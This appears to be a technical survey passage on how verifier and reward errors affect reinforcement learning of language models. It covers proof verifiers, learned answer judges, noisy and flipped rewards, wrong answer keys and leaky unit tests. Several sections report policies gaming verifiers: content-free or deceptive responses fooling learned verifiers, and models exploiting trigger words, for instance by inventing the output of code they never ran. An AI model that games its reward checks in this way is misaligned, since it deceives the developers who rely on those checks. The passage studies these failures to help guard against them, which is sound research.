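A proof often has no final answer to compare, so a verifier has to judge the argument. To train such a verifier, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with minor gaps 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then score it, with the reward

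1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert's score is 0, a verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward even if the flaws it lists do not exist. To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, trained a "meta-verifier" to imitate those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. Because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's grades, grades from independent experts would be stronger evidence that the criticisms had improved.

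The researchers then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. This model also had to criticize and score its own proof, and this self-evaluation accounted for 24% of the maximum reward. If the proof was worthless, the model could still earn that 24% by correctly explaining the flaws, but it earned nothing if it rated the proof as perfect.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labeling. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw held up, it received a score of 1. The software discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labeling, and in spot checks its labels agreed well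 with expert judgment. However, the process labels a flawed proof correct whenever the current verifier cannot find the flaw, so the next verifier may learn to miss the same kind of flaw.

For the hardest competition problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Requiring unanimity is much stricter than requiring a majority. Assuming the checks are independent, if each has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, a flawed proof passes all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. Unanimity also rejects many correct proofs, since a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check means that a correct proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. Repeating the check does not help if the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all.

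Mathematicians graded the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

Training against a verifier requires many verdicts, so the verifier's speed matters too. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small proof-writing model whose developers used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge during training because it was smaller and faster.

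#### Step labels from a proof checker

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to label proof steps without human graders. A language model writes each step of a proof in English and in Lean, without feedback on whether the Lean version works. Lean then checks the steps in order. Every step before the first failure is labeled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". A second model tries to filter out failures caused only by the Lean code. The resulting dataset contains 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps, and a verifier trained on it reads only the English.

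The "incorrect" labels are less reliable than the "correct" ones. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that most often came from the formal code. But in each of the two largest remaining types, Claude had judged 13 of 30 sampled steps sound. A verifier trained on these labels may therefore learn to reject some valid steps.

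Even so, after training on the labels with GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same amount of training on PRM800K gave 60.3%. The held-out proofs came from the same source as the new training data, which favored the new verifier. On ProcessBench, an older benchmark for finding errors in solutions, the PRM800K verifier scored higher, 83.0 to 74.9.

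Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested larger commercial models on graded proofs of olympiad-level problems. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 85.4%, while the small trained verifier scored 66.4%. If correct and flawed proofs were equally common, the best model would misjudge about one in seven proofs.

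### Comparing answers with a reference

A reference answer makes the task easier, because the verifier only has to decide whether two answers match. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied errors by both rules and language models. Gupta and Joshi give their error rates on MATH-500:

| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
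|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |

The language model accepted incorrect responses and rejected correct ones more often. If half of a policy's responses are correct, about 71% of the responses this model accepts will be correct. If only 10% are correct, the figure falls to about 22%.

Other models are more accurate. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared specialized verifiers with general models on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Alibaba's QwQ-32B answered each question, and human experts decided whether its answer matched the reference answer.

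xVerify-8B-I, a specialized verifier, judged about 90% of the answers correctly and accepted 85% of the correct ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a general model, accepted 94% of the correct answers, but its overall accuracy was only 82%. Since 45% of the answers were correct, these figures imply that the general model accepted nearly 30% of wrong answers, compared with about 6% for the specialized one. Training on verification seems to make a model stricter, so it accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects valid answers in unusual forms. In mathematics, xVerify-8B-I accepted only 56% of the correct answers. Qwen3-14B, another general model, is an exception to this pattern, as it accepted 94% of the correct answers and had an overall accuracy of 91%.

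An unrelated benchmark, also called VerifyBench, has a set of hard cases. Gupta and Joshi report that general models were about 20 percentage points less accurate on these cases than on standard ones, while the best systems lost about 8 points.

A developer can limit a language model judge's false positives by having it review only the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested this combination. The combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct responses than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the responses it accepted were correct.

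Some learned verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers made the wrong responses by corrupting text, so these errors may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. A lower acceptance threshold would reject fewer correct responses but accept more wrong ones.

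### Stronger generators and harder problems

A verifier's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the response. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions, without reference answers, to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

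Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model may overlook a case early and reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. Aletheia included an evaluation on programs from stronger models in which the wrong programs still failed at least half of their tests. One version of the verifier chose the correct program 40.5% of the time in this evaluation, compared with 38.8% for programs from weaker models. Guessing would have scored 32%, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that mistakes are hard to detect when a solution is close to correct.

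This limits what a verifier can add to a strong model. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution. If a weak model is right 50% of the time and the verifier catches 68% of its mistakes, filtering raises its accuracy to 76%. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and the verifier catches 17% of its mistakes, filtering raises its accuracy only to 83%. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between a small and a larger Gemma model from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

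The lower detection rate for strong models supports the concern that a fixed verifier will miss a larger share of a policy's mistakes as training goes on. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training.

The main effect of harder problems was that verifiers rejected more correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi, describing the same study, report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and on hard problems their own solutions are often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. The share of wrong solutions that verifiers caught did not vary consistently with difficulty.

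In training, these false rejections can deny a policy the reward for its rare successes, and a more capable verifier does not necessarily prevent them. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying solutions. But on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and GPT-4o was little better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A reference answer should help on hard problems because the verifier does not then need to solve them itself.

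### Judges that make the same mistakes

As the judges in Weaver's data showed, verifiers often accept the same wrong answers, so a panel is worth less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula for *n* equally correlated votes is

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

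where *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two votes when *r* is about 0.44. Cleverer ways of combining the nine verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

The tests of LeanPRM show a similar overlap. Four commercial models each mislabeled at least one step in roughly 20% to 28% of the 200 held-out proofs. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one proof. They failed together on 26. Some of those proofs may have wrong labels, which would make every accurate verifier appear to err. Either way, agreement among the four models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

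### When a policy trains against a learned verifier

Accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not show how well a verifier will perform once a policy is trained to raise the verifier's score. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and tested it on responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct responses it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted responses that were correct from 68% to 73%. They then used the verifier to recheck responses the rule-based checker rejected while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. At each saved checkpoint, GPT-4o, as the oracle, judged the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems.

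The fine-tuned verifier's reward stayed close to the oracle reward for about 450 training steps. It then rose sharply while the oracle reward did not, and the policy's accuracy on benchmarks collapsed. The policy had begun to produce responses with no mathematical content, which many learned verifiers can wrongly accept as correct. The training reward stayed close to the oracle reward in runs with the rule-based checker alone, or with the same verifier before fine-tuning.

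Huang and colleagues then tested several verifiers on 13 types of deceptive response to about 470 problems. Fine-tuning had made their verifier more accurate on ordinary responses but easier to fool with five of the six representative types they reported in detail.

Generative verifiers were generally easier to fool than discriminative ones, which give a verdict without reasoning first. One type of response fooled a small Qwen mathematics model 77.9% of the time. On the six representative types, neither of the two discriminative verifiers accepted more than 1.1% of the deceptive responses. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in a response can disrupt a verifier's written reasoning. But both discriminative verifiers were xVerify models, trained on about 190,000 verification examples, and that training may explain their resistance as much as the lack of written reasoning does.

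## How much error can training tolerate when the model cannot exploit it?

A verifier that often makes mistakes can still train a policy well if the mistakes are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It might accept each wrong response with 10% probability and reject each correct one with 20% probability, independently of its verdicts on identical responses. The policy cannot learn which wrong responses will pass, because no feature distinguishes them from the wrong responses that fail.

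If a verifier's errors are random, every wrong response has the same chance of passing. As long as correct responses have a better chance, the policy maximizes its expected reward by always being correct. Random errors therefore do not impose the accuracy ceiling that Dorner and colleagues derived for training. Their derivation assumes a verifier that always gives the same response the same score.

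### Youden's index

Averaged over many verdicts, a correct response earns a reward equal to the verifier's true-positive rate, and a wrong response earns one equal to its false-positive rate. The difference between them is Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

An oracle has a J of 1. A verifier has a J of 0 if it accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate, and a negative J if it accepts wrong responses at a higher rate. J can be low even when most verdicts are right. If the policy solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a verifier that rejects every response is right 98% of the time but has a J of 0.

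GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which lowers the averages for correct and wrong responses equally and leaves the gap at J. It then divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts a share *q* of a large group, the standard deviation is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by:

J ÷ √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose 20% of the responses are correct, and the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 20% of the correct ones, so J is 0.7. Out of 100 responses, the verifier accepts 16 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so *q* is 0.24, the standard deviation is 0.427 and the gap is about 1.64. With an oracle, *q* would be 0.2, the standard deviation 0.4 and the gap 2.5. A third of the rewarded responses are wrong, but the update still favors correct responses, about two-thirds as strongly as it would with an oracle.

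Two verifiers with the same J can produce different gaps. On this problem, a verifier gives a gap of 2.02 if its only fault is rejecting 30% of correct responses, and 1.41 if its only fault is accepting 30% of wrong ones. False positives shrink the gap more here because they push the share of accepted responses towards one half, where the standard deviation is largest. If the policy were right 80% of the time, the two figures would swap. The differences are smaller in small groups.

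### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to derive how a policy's success rate changes during training. They treat each problem as a choice among a few recurring lines of reasoning, some correct and some wrong. In the simplest case, with one of each, the probability *p* of a wrong response changes at the rate

−η × (J ÷ σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

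where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every quantity in this expression is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, however small, wrong responses become steadily rarer and accuracy approaches 100%. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts at random. If J is negative, the correct responses die out. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate": errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

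The result depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Their rates can change during training, but J must stay positive for accuracy to keep rising.
- Each update is small and uses fresh responses from the current policy.
- The base model sometimes solves the problem. If *p* is exactly 1, nothing changes.
- No penalty holds the policy close to a reference model.
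- Each problem stands alone, so what the policy learns on one problem does not affect another.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then randomly changed some of the verdicts. The base model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems with one attempt. The table shows the model's accuracy after training, averaged over five runs.

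| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a verifier that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write longer responses that hit the length limit. The software gives these responses zero reward even if they were heading toward a correct answer, which would push the true J below −0.1.

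The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 produced different results, as the gap formula implies. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight as in these runs, the average gap is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their analysis of the last stage of training, in which the error rate falls faster when there are no false negatives. But that analysis favors the verifier with only false positives, which did worse, and policies with less than 21% accuracy were far from the last stage.

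### How slower learning becomes lower accuracy

Rad and colleagues stopped every run after two passes through the training problems, so the experiment cannot show whether the noisier runs would have caught up. Developers also stop training at a fixed budget, so a policy that learns more slowly ends up less accurate.

Their equation gives an estimate of how much verifier error slows training. On a problem that the policy initially solves 20% of the time, the verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives would raise the success rate to about 64% in the time an oracle would take to raise it to 80%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 50% more updates. If J were 0.1, training could take longer than any developer would fund, even though the theory still predicts perfect accuracy eventually.

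A penalty for moving away from a reference model makes the loss permanent. Developers usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the reference model. For an ideal policy that maximizes its average reward, without GRPO's normalization, minus β times the KL divergence, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(J ÷ β). With β at 0.25 and a reference model that is right 20% of the time, an oracle would raise accuracy to 93%, while a verifier with a J of 0.7 would raise it to 80%. Further training would not close the gap. Rad and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty behaves similarly, settling at a stable point short of perfect accuracy.

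Gupta and Joshi describe a study that combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data. Random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. These runs left out clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the setup caused part of the loss.

### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

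In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a model could still learn when many of its rewards were wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. For a random share of questions, they reversed the reward of every response, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed (a J of 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. Training collapsed when they reversed 50%.

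Much of that improvement did not require a verifier. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the policy for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the responses grew so long that they exceeded the length limit. Correct verdicts therefore added only about 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing 40% of them lost 3.8 of those points. The very low starting accuracy also makes the policy seem to have learned more than it did. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) measured the same base model at 41.6% on MATH-500 under its own test conditions, so the early gains probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

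Lv and colleagues also trained policies on open-ended questions with real reward models, whose errors are not random. Policies trained with reward models that were 85% and 75% accurate performed about equally well, but the policy trained with a 65% accurate reward model did much worse. That reward model's scores also clustered near the middle of the scale, which weakened the training signal further.

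Tolerance also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning, which hurt it even with clean rewards.

#### A more careful sweep

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, repeated this kind of experiment on programming problems, with several runs at each noise level. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, sampling 16 programs per problem. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. With a given probability, they reversed every test result for all 16 programs, and they decided again at random each time the problem came up. The table shows the average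 reward on 90 validation problems near the end of training, measured with correct test results. The average before training was 0.487.

| Groups reversed | J | Validation reward | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
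| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At error rates up to 20%, the average loss is less than one point, but the intervals include losses of nearly three points. The training budget helps explain why this loss is much smaller than the one Rad and colleagues found. Their policies saw each problem twice, while the policies here saw each one about 33 times, which gave the errors time to average out.

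Llama 3.1 8B was unstable in this setup too. With clean rewards, its validation reward peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. The collapse that Lv and colleagues saw may therefore have been due as much to the model's instability as to the noise. In a preliminary test on GPQA, a science question benchmark, Qwen3 8B scored about the same with 30% of groups reversed (60.3%) as with clean rewards (60.0%), but Plesner and colleagues ran each setting only once.

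#### The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate

Reversing every reward in a group is an unusually mild form of error. If *A* is the list of advantages in the group, the reversal turns it into −*A*. When this happens with probability *p*, the average is (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*. The average update is weaker but still points the right way as long as *p* is below one half.

Errors on individual responses do more damage than errors that reverse a whole group. If every program in a group fails, reversing the whole group gives them all the same reward, and the policy still learns nothing. Reversing only one program's reward gives that failed program a large advantage. At an error rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 when they reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed all the tests for individual programs, and 0.852 when they reversed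 individual test results. Clean training gave 0.884. GLM4 9B also did worse with errors on individual programs or tests. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the direction of the results contradicts Lv and colleagues' assumption that errors on individual responses would have little effect.

The average reward for a given program is the same under all these patterns, so we cannot predict the outcome from J alone. Real checkers probably fall in between. An answer checker that cannot parse a reference answer may reject every correct response in a group, while a formatting error affects only some of them.

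Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but the current version of their paper no longer concludes from the results that precision is generally preferable to recall. For each group of programs, the software randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a failure and, separately, whether to turn every failure into a pass. If it made only one of these changes, all the programs in the group received the same reward and the policy learned nothing from their test results. If it made both, the rewards were reversed. With a false-negative rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a group is unaffected 66.5% of the time, uninformative 32% of the time and reversed 1.5% of the time. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

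### Can random rewards improve a model?

When J is zero, the verifier gives no information about correctness, and the theory predicts no systematic change. Rad and colleagues saw almost none, while policies got worse in experiments by Lv and colleagues and by Plesner and colleagues. But when Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding any response that contained a boxed answer added 13.8 points, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label added 24.1.

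These rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains on Qwen models.

Shao, Li and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping favors whatever the model already tends to do. With a typical setting, an update stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping only limits how far its probability can fall, to 72%. For a token with a probability of 1%, both limits apply. Random rewards and penalties therefore do not quite cancel out, and likely tokens become more likely.

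In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is to write Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training. Shao, Li and colleagues found that, before training, responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a complete switch to code 11.5. Something else must account for the rest of the 21.4-point gain.

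*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges the clipping explanation. In repeated runs with the same model and random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the cases where it could have applied. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model's responses less varied, but this alone did not make them more accurate.

**Contamination.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that the model had seen in pretraining. On this account, Qwen2.5 already assigns a high probability to memorized MATH-500 answers, and training with random rewards helps it retrieve them once it has learned the answer format. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data, and random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on the longer ones. The original results partly support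 this explanation. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

In the later conference version of their paper, Chen et al. (2026) argue that random rewards can help even without contamination, because a strong model produces fewer wrong responses for them to reinforce by mistake. This explains why random rewards would harm a strong model less. It explains less clearly why they would improve the model, since they penalize its correct responses just as often.

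The starting score is another problem. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a meaningless prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported scores differ from official or standardized ones. Part of the apparent learning may therefore only make up for an unsuitable prompt.

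The explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably varies with the setup. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts are mathematics problems. When the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, accuracy hardly changes on MATH and falls on another competition benchmark, AMC. The rewards also differ, since a random reward does not depend on the response, a reward for boxed answers can teach the format, and a reward for matching an incorrect label depends heavily on the label. In each case, a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that training tolerates verifier errors, unless the same rewards also work on new problems and other models.

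### Wrong answer keys

An incorrect reference answer produces the same errors every time, so they never average out, and J for that problem is negative.

Shao, Li and colleagues obtained their 24.1-point gain with labels that were supposedly all wrong, taken from the model's own incorrect answers to training problems. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to match two forms of the same answer. They used GPT-5 Pro, an answer checker and manual review to remove 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

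They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. The policy trained on wrong labels scored lower than the one trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for boxing its answer. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less harm, and having 10% wrong lowered scores by about 1.5 points. Five modified training algorithms did not reduce the drop when 50% of the labels were wrong.

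Even with every label wrong, the policy was more accurate on a single attempt than the base model. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that the policy would eventually stop giving correct answers to the training problems, but it treats each problem separately. Training on these problems could teach the policy a format or style that helps on other problems, and the wrong answers it learns would rarely carry over to them. But with more than one attempt, the share of problems the trained policy solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the base model's. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, single-attempt accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's.

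Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, policies trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang also object that the random flips in Lv and colleagues' experiments do not resemble the errors of a fixed, rule-based checker.

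### Leaky unit tests

Weak unit tests also make the same mistake every time, but they still reward correct programs. A suite that accepts all the correct programs for a task and 30% of the wrong ones has a J of 0.7.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a study with preregistered main analyses, Zhang (2026) measured how such tests affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. Five runs used the original test suite, and five used the extra tests from MBPP+.

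The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, the policy trained on the weak tests finished 0.20 points behind the comparison policy. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Results were similar for two other small models.

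Only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong, so some of the inflated reward came from disagreements between the two sets of tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during the 400 updates, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. A larger model or a longer run might still learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

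Developers can find many of the weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The accepted mistakes may have done little harm because they had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different and none showed signs of deliberate cheating. Reinforcing a bug on one task did not teach the policy a general way to pass the tests on another.

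## When do verifier errors stall or destroy learning?

Verifier errors do the most damage when the policy can learn to cause them. If a verifier accepts every response that contains a certain phrase, training reinforces the phrase and makes it more common, so the false-positive rate climbs. A low initial rate therefore doesn't guarantee that training will go well. The policy's accuracy may stop improving or fall almost to zero, depending on what it learns along with the phrase.

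### Over-optimized reward models

Researchers first measured this problem in reward models that predict human preferences. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on the labels. They then used PPO to train policies to raise a proxy's score.

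The proxy's score kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. It followed the formula

true reward = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The true reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and declines from there. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a policy could move further from its starting point before the decline and reach a higher peak. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher.

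Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise cannot explain the decline. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then favors high noise as well as high reward, so each extra point of score brings only half a point of true reward on average, but the true reward still rises. For it to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the proxy's errors must depend on something that the policy learns to produce. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later researchers found the same rise and fall in preference training without a separate reward model.

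A verifier that only accepts or rejects limits the reward to 1, whereas a policy can keep raising its score from a reward model. Once every response passes, the policy stops changing, whether its answers are right or wrong. Developers also tend to trust accept-or-reject verifiers more than reward models. Gupta and Joshi mention a training method, PRIME, whose developers called exact matching unhackable.

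### Planting errors in a perfect checker

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added errors to a perfect checker. The problems were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could check the answers exactly. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 updates, each using four responses to each of 64 new problems. The flawed checker supplied the reward, and the original checker, the oracle, measured true accuracy.

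The researchers distinguish four outcomes. In an ideal run, the verifier makes almost no errors. In a delayed run, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but eventually reaches a similar level. On a plateau, accuracy improves and then settles at a lower level than in the ideal run. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

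| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers less than 10% away from the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
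| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Some of the delayed runs had not caught up by the end. OLMo3-7B, trained with a checker that rejected half of its correct answers, was still 13.5 points behind. The gains at the plateaus are also smaller than they look. Qwen3-1.7B's rise to 64.3% was modest, because before training it already scored 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6. It scored 20.6% at the higher temperature used for training.

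The collapse does not fit the theory of random errors, which predicts that accuracy falls only if J is negative. The "python" checker accepted every correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not drop below zero. But its errors were not random, because it accepted every wrong response that contained "python" and rejected every other wrong response. The policy could therefore raise its reward by shifting toward wrong responses that contained the word.

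When the trigger, the word that made the checker accept a response, was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote a short program and invented its output, since they had no way to run it. One such response gave −33.0534 for the sum above instead of 79.637. With the tolerance for near misses, the false-positive rate was close to 1 after about 50 updates. Almost every response then passed, so the policy had little left to learn from.

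### Conditional advantage

To explain why one trigger causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage using the oracle's rewards, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(*t*) = (sum of oracle advantages of responses containing *t*) ÷ (number of responses containing *t*)

In the earlier example of eight responses, the two correct ones each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If a phrase appears in both correct responses and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage in that group is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

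The researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training, and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. They describe four of these runs in detail:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Uses the phrase in correct working |
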